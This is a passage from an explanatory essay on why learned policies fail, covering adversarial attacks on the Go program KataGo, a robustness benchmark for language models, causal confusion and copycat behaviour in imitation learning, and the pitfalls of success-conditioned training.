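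KataGo normally protects its stones extremely well. As in the StarCraft test with the blocked building squares, the purpose is the same but the situation is unfamiliar, so the failure suggests that KataGo lacks a general grasp of how to keep stones alive. KataGo learned by playing against itself, as Leela did, so human habits don't explain the failure either.

Tseng and colleagues tested several defences. KataGo's developer had already started some of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary, but when the researchers trained that adversary further, it won 92% of games. They also alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The table gives results against the defended programs. A search step is roughly one position that the program examines before it moves.

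| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

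The nine-round program could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker found another ring attack with less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defence. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, was also vulnerable, as were other strong programs such as Leela Zero and FineArt.

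One explanation is that KataGo's learned method for judging whether a group is in danger gives the wrong answer for rings. In that case, KataGo would respond to the danger if it could detect it. The gift attack is harder to explain this way. The adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking one back. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would have gained nothing even without the rule.

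### Easy questions with small changes

Language models can fail in a similar way on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 families of four questions each. The questions in a family differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture, but require the same skill. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

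The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. Their strictest score is the chance that four answers to each of the four questions, 16 in all, are correct. If *c* is the number of correct answers out of six, the score for a family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 5/15 on that family. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score.

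Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions, though not across whole families. Among the top 12 models, most of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill a family tests should tend to fail all four.

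More often, the models misread the pictures, which Kelly and colleagues say caused 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been altered. This error is much like building a wall against flying enemies. It accounts for fewer than 1% of all answers, but most of the questions were not altered versions of familiar ones. The classification is also approximate, because one of the tested language models produced it. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

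The exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions, because its designers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human raters solved 90.8% of the original questions, but they answered each only once, so there is no human result for the strict score. The exam is better evidence that high average accuracy can hide particular failures than that the best models are less reliable than people.

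### What a failure or a pass is worth

Perception errors would also make the StarCraft tests harder to interpret. If AlphaStar walls its ramp against flying enemies, it may not have recognised them. The tester can check by looking at AlphaStar's other choices. If it builds weapons that shoot only at aircraft and still closes the ramp, it has evidently detected the flying enemies, and the wall is more likely to be a habit.

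One can check for a shortage of capacity by giving the policy more time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one version of Google's Gemini 4 scored 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions with little reasoning and 97.5% with much more. On visual questions, the same increase raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Extra search also helped KataGo's December 2023 network. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the retrained ring attack's win rate against it fell from 65% at 4,096 search steps to 27% at 65,536. Such an improvement suggests that the policy had some of what it needed but couldn't always use it in time.

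A pass can also mislead. Suppose a policy that understands the wall's purpose leaves the ramp open against flying enemies in 95% of games, and a policy that follows the cue does so in 5%. Seeing the ramp left open in one game multiplies the odds that the policy understands the purpose by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Now suppose the cue-following policy has seen many air attacks on snow and has learned to leave the ramp open in exactly that case, and does so 90% of the time. The same observation then multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell which calculation applies. *Humanity's First Exam* addresses part of this problem by keeping 432 of its 544 questions private.

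Wider training can let a policy pass the test without understanding the tactic, but it can also make the policy more reliable. A policy trained against enough kinds of attack may behave correctly in all the situations that matter, and then it makes little practical difference whether it has grasped the tactic's purpose or learned a list of exceptions. The defended Go programs had not reached that point. Training against some ring-shaped attacks left them open to others, even though the rings look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to answer.

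Measuring how far a policy's correct behaviour extends makes more sense than giving a single verdict on whether it understands a tactic. AlphaStar might repair a wall on a familiar ramp but not on a wider one, or stop walling against aircraft only after losing several workers to them. Either would show a partial grasp of what the wall is for. A tester could find the limits of that grasp by making the ramp, the gap and the enemy differ a little more each time from those in the human games.

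## Why does a policy trained to predict an expert's actions learn the wrong reasons for them?

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. This error, called causal confusion, occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it.

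A made-up example shows why training favours the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, a tenth of a second apart. A pedestrian is in the road five times, for 20 frames each time, and the driver brakes for exactly that long. The light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier.

| Pedestrian in the road | Brake light | Frames | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | 5 | Starts braking |
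| Yes | On | 95 | Keeps braking |
| No | On | 5 | Releases the brake |
| No | Off | 895 | Drives on |

The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver in 990 of the 1,000 frames and fails only in the ten that matter, where the driver starts or stops braking. When this policy takes over the car, the light is off, so it doesn't brake. Only braking turns the light on, so the light stays off and the policy never brakes.

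Predicting from the pedestrian would match the driver in all 1,000 frames, but a pedestrian is harder to recognise in an image than a light. Suppose the network is right about the pedestrian in 97% of frames. It would then make 30 errors, against 10 if it predicted from the light. Using both doesn't solve the problem, because the network will detect a pedestrian while the light is off in about 32 frames, and 27 of those are false alarms. The driver brakes in only 15% of the 32 frames, so the best prediction is to drive on. A policy that always takes the most likely action will therefore never start braking for a pedestrian, and one that samples actions according to their probabilities will brake more than half a second late on average.

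### Observing the light and setting it

The light predicts braking because both go back to the same earlier event:

$$\text{brake now}\leftarrow\text{pedestrian now}\leftarrow\text{pedestrian before}\rightarrow\text{brake before}\rightarrow\text{light now}$$

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and no arrow runs from the light to the driver's next action. De Haan and colleagues draw the general version of this graph. In it, the previous situation and action influence everything the policy sees now, but only some of what it sees influences the expert. The rest can still correlate with the expert's action because the same past influences both.

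In the recording, the driver brakes in 95 of the 100 frames with the light on and in 5 of the 900 with it off:

$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})=0.95,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light off})\approx 0.006$$

Now suppose somebody wires the bulb to a switch and turns it on and off at random while the driver carries on as before. This intervention cuts the arrow into the light. The driver ignores the bulb and brakes in 10% of frames either way:

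$$p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light off}))=0.10$$

Cloning learns the first pair of numbers, which stay correct only while the expert is driving. Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light. De Haan and colleagues argue that to withstand any change of this kind, a policy must predict what the expert would do if somebody set the observations by hand. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a model that predicts this correctly for every possible setting must also have the right causal graph.

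### More information, worse driving

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Pong and two other Atari games, they added a small symbol for the action to a corner of the screen. In two simulated control tasks, MountainCar (getting an underpowered car up a hill) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), they added the action to the policy's numerical inputs. The comparison policies had the same network and demonstrations, but received the ordinary screen in the games and a random number in place of the action in the control tasks.

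All the policies predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's score. The policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the symbol showing the previous action made one policy better than the other at predicting the expert's actions but worse at playing the game.

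A printed symbol is an artificial cue, but a record of the recent past contains the same information. De Haan and colleagues cite another group's results from the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. That group compared two policies with the same design, one of which also received the car's recent path.

| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
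|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted held-out driving better than the policy without it, but covered little more than half the distance. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, would have made the held-out predictions worse. The ranges for collisions overlap widely, so the distance is the stronger result. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the policy drive worse.

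### Choosing among all subsets of the inputs

A standard way to look for the true causes in the recordings is to test whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, measuring in bits how much information each input carries about the expert's action.

| Input | Information about the action | Information beyond what the past already gives |
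|---|---|---|
| True cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| True cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The method fails because the past almost completely determines the car's present position and speed. Once the past is known, the true causes add almost no information, and the misleading input happens to add the most.

Their repair therefore learns a policy for every possible answer and then tests the answers by acting. If there are *n* inputs, each is either a cause or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible subsets. A single network can hold a policy for each one:

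$$\pi_G(x)=f\bigl([\,x\odot G,\;G\,]\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the list of inputs and *G* is a list of *n* zeros and ones. ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, which blanks every input whose entry in *G* is zero. The network *f* also receives *G* itself, so it can distinguish a blanked input from one that is really zero. Training draws a new random *G* each time and fits *f* to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs.

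MountainCar has three inputs and so only eight subsets. For Pong, the researchers compressed the screen into 30 numbers, which gives about a billion. To avoid trying them all, they let the network play with a random subset, recorded the total reward, and fitted one weight *w* to each input by linear regression. They then drew the next subset with probability

$$p(G)\propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_iG_i\Bigr)$$

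so that inputs that went with higher rewards appeared more often. Where an expert was available, they could instead pick out the situations in which the subsets disagreed most and ask what to do there.

After a few dozen trial runs on MountainCar and Hopper, the method selected the correct inputs, and the policy scored nearly as well as one that had never seen the previous action. DAgger, which asks the expert to label situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do as well. On Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed symbol. But asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

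The repair also depends on having causes and non-causes in separate inputs. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by rotating them, the score after trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the score after expert queries from −140 to −165. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, tried the repair on six simulated robots. It couldn't run on the two with the most inputs, and on the other four it did no better than plain cloning.

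Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which observations to mask from the policy without using rewards or asking the expert further questions. They set the starting state of each demonstration at random. For each observation, they then look for state variables that are statistically related both to it and to the expert's actions soon afterwards, and they mask the observation if they find none. They prove that this never masks a true cause of the expert's actions if the expert reacts only to information about the underlying state and some technical conditions hold. They tested the method on two simple control tasks.

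Masking can't help when the cause is missing from the inputs. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes robots that learned to pull objects out of tight spaces. A human operator can feel the arm press against something, which a policy with only cameras and joint positions cannot do. Adding force sensors made the robot gentler, which suggests that giving the policy the information behind the expert's actions can also reduce causal confusion. In the brake-light example, this would mean adding a camera that detects pedestrians more reliably.

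### The car that stays stopped

The inertia problem occurs when a driving policy that receives its own speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. At ten frames a second, a driver who waits a minute at a red light contributes 600 frames with the car at rest, and starts moving in only one of them. A policy that relies only on speed to predict that the car will stay still is right in the other 599. Once stopped, this policy never moves if it always takes the most likely action. If it samples actions from the learned probabilities instead, it waits another minute on average, whatever the colour of the light.

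Wen and colleagues saw something similar in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Cloned policies that received the last two observations earned an average reward of 820, against 1,336 for the expert, and some never started to move from rest. A method that discouraged the policy from repeating itself raised the average to 1,250. These averages include robots that started moving, so they don't measure how much of the shortfall came from inertia alone.

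Removing the past isn't a good solution. A Half-Cheetah policy that saw only the current observation, which gave the positions of its joints but not their speeds, scored −38. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an older compromise for cars, which removes past positions from half of the training examples. The paper's own approach combines imitation with reinforcement learning. This seems the more direct remedy for a car that stays stopped, because a reward for making progress would penalise waiting at a green light, which barely affects the imitation loss.

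### The policy that repeats its last action

A driving policy that keeps a stopped car stopped is a special case of a policy that repeats its last action. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. It arises when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its input, for instance by comparing the last two camera images.

Researchers measured how predictable a policy's actions were by training a small separate network to guess the policy's next action from its previous nine. On Hopper, the average squared error of the guesses was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, which made the clone about eight times more predictable by this measure. The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six robots, and the larger the gap, the worse the clone tended to score. On the two-legged Walker2d, one clone fell over because it kept its right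 knee straight when it should have bent it.

To discourage copying, they split the policy into an encoder, which summarises the observations, and a decoder, which chooses the action from the summary. They trained an opposing network to recover the previous action from the summary, and trained the encoder to make this difficult. The opposing network also receives the current action, because otherwise the encoder would have to remove everything the two actions have in common, much of which the policy needs. They also limited how much information the summary could carry.

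The average reward on Walker2d rose from 592 to 1,296, still well below the expert's 2,428. On Hopper, training with the opponent alone made the error in predicting unseen expert actions about ten times larger, yet the reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant when policies worked from images.

Newer robot policies can have the opposite weakness. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared older policies that output a single best guess with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements. The older policies' actions were again easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's were. Although the diffusion policies received long histories, they failed to learn how one movement should follow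 from another, and their actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's.

Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. On four real tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops, it succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy with history but without the extra training almost always failed on three of the four tasks. The remedy for a policy that copies its past too closely may therefore be wrong for one that uses its past too little.

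*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens the history to a few important moments. A robot that has to put two spoonfuls of sugar into a cup may miss several times, which produces a history that no demonstration contains. The system uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to pick out the moments when sugar lands in the cup. The policy sees those moments and the current image, so a clumsy attempt looks much like a demonstration. On real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

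Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found a simpler remedy for policies trained on few demonstrations. During training, they vary how much of the past the policy sees, beginning with short histories and adding longer ones. Long-memory policies trained this way did as well as the best short-memory policies and, depending on the task, succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as they did with ordinary training. This looks like the best general remedy so far for robot arms, because nobody has to decide in advance which moments matter. Agarwal and colleagues also found that part of the benefit Torne and colleagues attributed to reconstructing past actions came from training the image-processing part of the policy on short histories and then freezing it.

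### A correction that turns into a copy

In all these cases, better data could in principle reveal that the cue is not the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which more data of any kind would not help. The method leaves a robot's large base policy unchanged and trains a small module to correct it. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action *h* and the action *b* that the base policy proposed.

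It seems natural to show the module the action that it is supposed to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. Call the module's correction Δ(b, x), where *x* stands for the camera images and the robot's position. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta(b,x)-(h-b)&=\bigl(b+\Delta(b,x)\bigr)-h\\
f(b,x)&=b+\Delta(b,x)\\
\Delta(b,x)&=f(b,x)-b
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the first line is the module's error in learning the correction. The right side is the error of a policy that outputs *b* + Δ and tries to match the operator's whole action. The second line defines that policy as *f*. The third line recovers the module from *f*, which is possible for any *f* because *b* is one of the module's inputs. So every module corresponds to exactly one policy with the same loss, and learning the correction is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch.

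For example, suppose the operator would move the gripper 7 millimetres to the right. If the base policy proposes 10, the correction is −3, and if it proposes 12, the correction is −5. A module that sees the proposal, *b*, can fit both by outputting 7 − *b*. Adding that correction to the proposal always gives 7, so the base policy no longer contributes, and the small module must work out the 7 from the images by itself.

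Guo and colleagues therefore give the module only the size of the proposed movement, not the proposed action itself. They tested this on a real robot arm inserting three kinds of plug, with ten attempts for each. The base policy, π0.5, had learned from five hours of demonstrations and succeeded in 10.0% of attempts. With two hours of human corrections, the module raised this to 53.3%. Retraining the base policy on the same corrections reached only 20.0%.

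A simulated task, sticking a soft pad onto a target area, tested the choice of inputs directly. The base policy succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. The module raised this to 95.0% when it did not receive the proposed action as input, but lowered it to 40.0% when it did. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. The base policy computes its action largely from the same images and joint positions that the module receives, so a module with unlimited capacity could reconstruct most of the proposal and cancel it without being shown it. Hiding the proposal probably helps because reconstructing an action is much harder for a small network than copying one from its input. Guo and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by writing its own proposed target into the next prompt,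 along with the positions where the operator took over and handed back control. Its success rate at putting a mug into a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The harm therefore comes from training a small module on the difference between the two actions, not from including the proposal in the input.

### Is the problem causality or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that de Haan and colleagues misdiagnosed the problem. In the experiments with the added previous action, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert. In that case

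$$p(a\mid s)=p(a\mid do(s))$$

where *s* is the complete situation. The brake-light table shows why. The driver brakes in both rows with a pedestrian and in neither row without one, so anyone who knows both inputs can tell that the light makes no difference. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, cloning would learn the right rule without any theory of causes.

On this account, the trouble starts because data and networks are limited. The policy makes a few errors, mostly when the expert changes from one action to another, and each error alters what it sees next. A car that brakes by mistake then sees that it has just braked and continues to brake. This is distribution shift caused by feedback. Spencer and colleagues correct for it by running the policy in a simulator and giving each recorded situation the weight

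$$\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often the policy or the expert meets situation *s*. A car that waits for its brake light will meet a pedestrian with the light off in 100 frames out of 1,000, while the recording has only 5. Those five frames therefore count 20 times as much, and ignoring the pedestrian becomes expensive. The method needs no further help from the expert, but the expert must have visited every kind of situation at least occasionally.

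Several results support this view. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came within the expert's margin of error on almost all of seven standard control tasks. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning did badly, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, a long history clearly hurt policies trained on 50 demonstrations but made no statistically significant difference with 200. With 50 demonstrations, one type of policy predicted unseen expert actions better as its history grew longer, but succeeded less often. This last comparison used only one training run.

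An experiment by Sobol Mark and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A robot had to enter the password 1112134, so it needed to track how many buttons it had already pressed. The researchers trained its network to report that number, which is what the policy should base its actions on. The network became better at counting in unseen expert demonstrations, but its counting accuracy during the robot's own attempts fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Accuracy fell because the network had learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only in expert demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories.

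But Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues would be right if something that influenced the expert were hidden from the policy. Cloning would then go wrong even with unlimited data. This happens in the brake-light example if the network misjudges whether a pedestrian is there in 3% of frames, because the driver knows the truth and the policy does not. When the network detects a pedestrian and the light is off, the driver brakes in 15% of the recorded frames. If somebody had switched the light at random, the driver would have braked in 78% of such frames, since most of the detections would then have been real. Recording a million more frames would only make the estimate of 15% more precise. Reweighting doesn't help either if the weights depend only on what the policy can observe, because every frame in that group then gets the same weight, whether or not the driver braked,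 and the share stays at 15%.

An experiment could use this difference to test the two accounts. Researchers would train two groups of policies on the same driving task, with one group lacking some information that the expert uses. Within each group, some policies would get more data, some reweighted data, and some recordings in which the researchers had set the cue at random. If limited data and feedback are the whole problem, more data and reweighting should eventually work in both groups. If hidden information matters, they should fail in the group that lacks it, while randomising the cue should still help. None of these studies made all these comparisons on one task.

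De Haan and colleagues also trained a Hopper policy with GAIL, a method in which the policy practises in the simulator and learns to behave so that a second network can't distinguish it from the expert. Adding the previous action to the policy's input made no significant difference. This result doesn't decide between the feedback account and the causal account, because it fits both. It fits the feedback account because the policy learned in situations that it had caused itself. The causal account predicts the same result because practice is a form of intervention, in which the policy's own choices determine the previous action that it sees.

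Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the original experiments, in which nothing important was hidden from the policy. Causal confusion in the stricter sense is more likely outside the laboratory, where an expert nearly always knows something the policy can't observe. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a human driver may brake because of a horn that no camera records.

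## Why can copying the actions of winners mislead?

Copying only the attempts that succeeded can mislead a learner because a winner may have been lucky, or may have known something that the learner can't see. The winner's action led to a win in the recording, but the same action would usually fail for the learner. Filtering for wins is still an obvious way to try to improve on plain cloning, since recordings of games contain bad play as well as good. DeepMind did something like this when it trained AlphaStar further on games that strong players had won.

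### Imitating only what worked

Success conditioning means training a policy to predict the actions in successful attempts. If π₀ is the policy that produced the recordings, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\ \text{success})$$

This is the probability that the old policy took action *a* in situation *s*, given that the attempt later succeeded. Bayes' rule turns it into

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

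where Q is the chance of success after taking *a* in *s*, and V is the average of Q over the actions that the old policy might take there. An action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely. An action that the demonstrators never took keeps a probability of zero, however good it is, so the filter can't teach a policy to repair a broken wall if no recording shows a repair.

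The method has many names. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds it in language model training, where developers have a model write many answers and then train it to reproduce the correct ones. DeepSeek used it to stabilise the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1. Decision Transformers are a variant that keeps all recordings, including failures. They learn to predict the next action from the situation and the return, the total reward that followed in the recording. To use one, the designers enter the return they want and the policy takes the action it predicts.

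Success conditioning is also close to reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful attempts change the policy. Russo shows that the first training step of success conditioning goes in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. The methods differ after that because REINFORCE collects new attempts after every step, while success conditioning keeps training on the old ones.

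### A gamble that sometimes pays

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a one-move game to show how luck misleads a return-conditioned policy. The player chooses between a safe action and two gambles. The policy learns from recordings of a player who made these choices at random.

| Action | Chance of a reward of exactly 1 | Average reward | Share of all recordings | Share of recordings with a reward of 1 |
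|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 100% | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Small gamble | 50% | −2.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Large gamble | 0% | −5 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the designers ask for a reward of 1, the policy copies the last column. It takes the small gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

although the safe action always pays 1. More recordings wouldn't change this, since the shares in the table are already exact. The trouble is that the filter has removed every small gamble that lost. In the recordings that remain, the gamble always pays, and no policy can make that happen in the real game.

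Paster and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy trained this way reliably reaches a goal only if

$$p(s_t\mid \text{history})=p(s_t\mid \text{history},\ \text{goal reached})$$

where *s* is the next situation and the history contains everything that happened before it, including the player's last action. In other words, learning that the attempt reached its goal must not reveal anything more about how the environment behaved. The condition always holds in a deterministic environment, where the same actions lead to the same result every time. Most of the standard tests for these methods were deterministic or nearly so, which had kept the problem out of sight.

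The researchers also built two larger tasks involving chance. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to block the rightmost column one time in five. Half the recordings came from a nearly perfect player, and half from one that put every disc in the rightmost column, relying on the opponent not to block it. If the first player won every game and the second won a fifth of them, one in six winning games would come from the second player. The other task was a short version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the player gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

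The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action leads to and deliberately keeps its estimates low. Paster and colleagues propose ESPER as the remedy.

| Task | Return conditioning with a transformer | Return conditioning with a simpler network | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
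| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The gambling scores are a little better than −0.17, but they varied by about 0.25 between training runs. The 0.8 for Connect Four is doubtful. The paper's text gives the best average return there as 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games, and the simpler network's 0.24 is consistent with that. ESPER is ahead either way, but if 0.8 is right, return conditioning beat CQL on this task. On 2048, return conditioning did no better with all 5 million recorded frames than with 5% of them.

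ESPER sorts the recorded attempts into groups according to what the player did, not how lucky the player was. One network gives each attempt a group label. A second network tries to predict what the environment will do next, using the label and everything that has happened so far. The first network learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\beta_1\log p(a_t\mid s_t,I)+\beta_2\log p(s_{t+1}\mid \text{history},I)\bigr]$$

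where *I* is the label and the two βs set the balance between the terms. The first term rewards labels that help to predict the player's actions. The second penalises labels that help to predict the environment, because such labels contain information about luck. Wen and colleagues used an opposing network in much the same way against copycat policies.

ESPER then calculates the average return of each group and trains a policy to predict actions from the situation and that average. In the gambling game, the groups correspond to the three actions, with averages of 1, −2.5 and −5. When asked for a return of 1, the policy now chooses only the safe action. But the method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that training two opposed networks can be sensitive to the settings.

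### Why the filter never lowers the success rate

Russo reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that exact success conditioning never makes a policy less successful. For a single decision the proof is short. The old policy succeeds with probability V, the average of Q. The new policy takes each action Q/V times as often, so its success rate V₊ is the average of Q²/V. The relative improvement is therefore

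$$\frac{V_+-V}{V}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{V^2}-1=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V^2}$$

and a variance can't be negative. Russo calls the right-hand side action-influence. It measures how much the chance of success depends on which action the old policy happens to take. It is zero if all those actions are equally good, or if the old policy always does the same thing.

Action-influence also equals the distance between the two policies, if one measures it by the chi-squared divergence:

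$$\chi^2(\pi_+\|\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\bigl(\pi_+(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\bigr)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

So the policy changes exactly as much as it improves. In tasks with many decisions, this equality holds in every situation if only the decision made there changes and the old policy makes all the later ones. If the new policy makes the later decisions too, the improvement is at least that large.

Russo illustrates a weak filter with two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. Each arm's success rate differs from this average by 0.005, so the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. Success conditioning raises the probability of pulling the better arm from 0.5 to 0.505, and the success rate from 0.500 to 0.50005. That is 1% of the possible gain, although one could tell from enough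 recordings which arm is better. If the designers repeated the procedure with fresh attempts each time, they would need about 230 rounds before the policy chose the better arm 99% of the time.

Whether a player completely closes a wall in StarCraft may seldom decide the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong players close their wall completely in 80% of games and win 52% of those, but win 50% of the games in which they leave a gap. Closed walls then appear in 80.6% of the winning games. Copying only the winners reduces the gaps from 20% of games to just 19.4%, because selecting for wins does little to correct a careless habit that rarely changes the result.

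The general result is that π₊ solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the best policy within a set distance of the old one:

$$\max_\pi L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\le\sum_s d_+(s)\,I(s)$$

Here L is the expected gain from changing the old policy's decisions one at a time, *d*₊(s) is how often successful attempts pass through situation *s*, and I(s) is the action-influence there. In other trust-region methods the designers choose the permitted distance, but here the recordings determine it.

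The chi-squared divergence is large when the new policy favours an action that the old policy rarely took, and fairly small when it drops one that the old policy often took. If the old policy chose equally between two openings, dropping one completely gives a divergence of 1. AlphaStar's penalty for leaving the cloned policy would instead have grown without limit as the probability of that opening approached zero. Success conditioning can therefore drop a human habit more easily, but only to the extent that the habit loses games.

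### When success isn't the objective

The gambling game satisfies Russo's theorem. Success there means a reward of exactly 1, which the old policy received in half its attempts. The new policy receives it with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{5}{6}$$

The average reward also rises, from −2.17 to −0.17, but it stays negative. When the small gamble fails, it loses 6 on average, which the success criterion records only as a failure. The theorem guarantees more successes by the chosen criterion but does not limit the size of the losses.

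The safe action is the best choice by both the criterion and the objective, so the mismatch between them is only part of the explanation. A single round of copying also stops too early. If the designers repeatedly let the new policy play and trained it on its successes, each round would halve the odds of the gamble. The average reward would be 0.3 after the second round and 0.997 after the tenth. A policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings in the ordinary way gets only the first round.

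In other cases the criterion does favour the wrong action, and repeating the procedure makes things worse. Russo imagines 100 options that each pay between 0 and 1. One pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay close to nothing or close to the maximum. If success means a payment above 0.8, the steady option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. If the threshold is raised to 0.99, those rates fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so someone who copies only the choices that pass it will learn to prefer the volatile options.

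Russo's formula for this trade-off compares the chosen criterion with a faithful one, in which a payment of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the chosen criterion}}{\text{gain with the faithful criterion}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}}\times\text{correlation}$$

Ĩ is the action-influence under the chosen criterion. The correlation is between the two criteria's estimates of how good each action is. A demanding criterion can separate good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, which is why a threshold of 0.8 works better here than the faithful criterion. Once the correlation turns negative, the policy gets worse.

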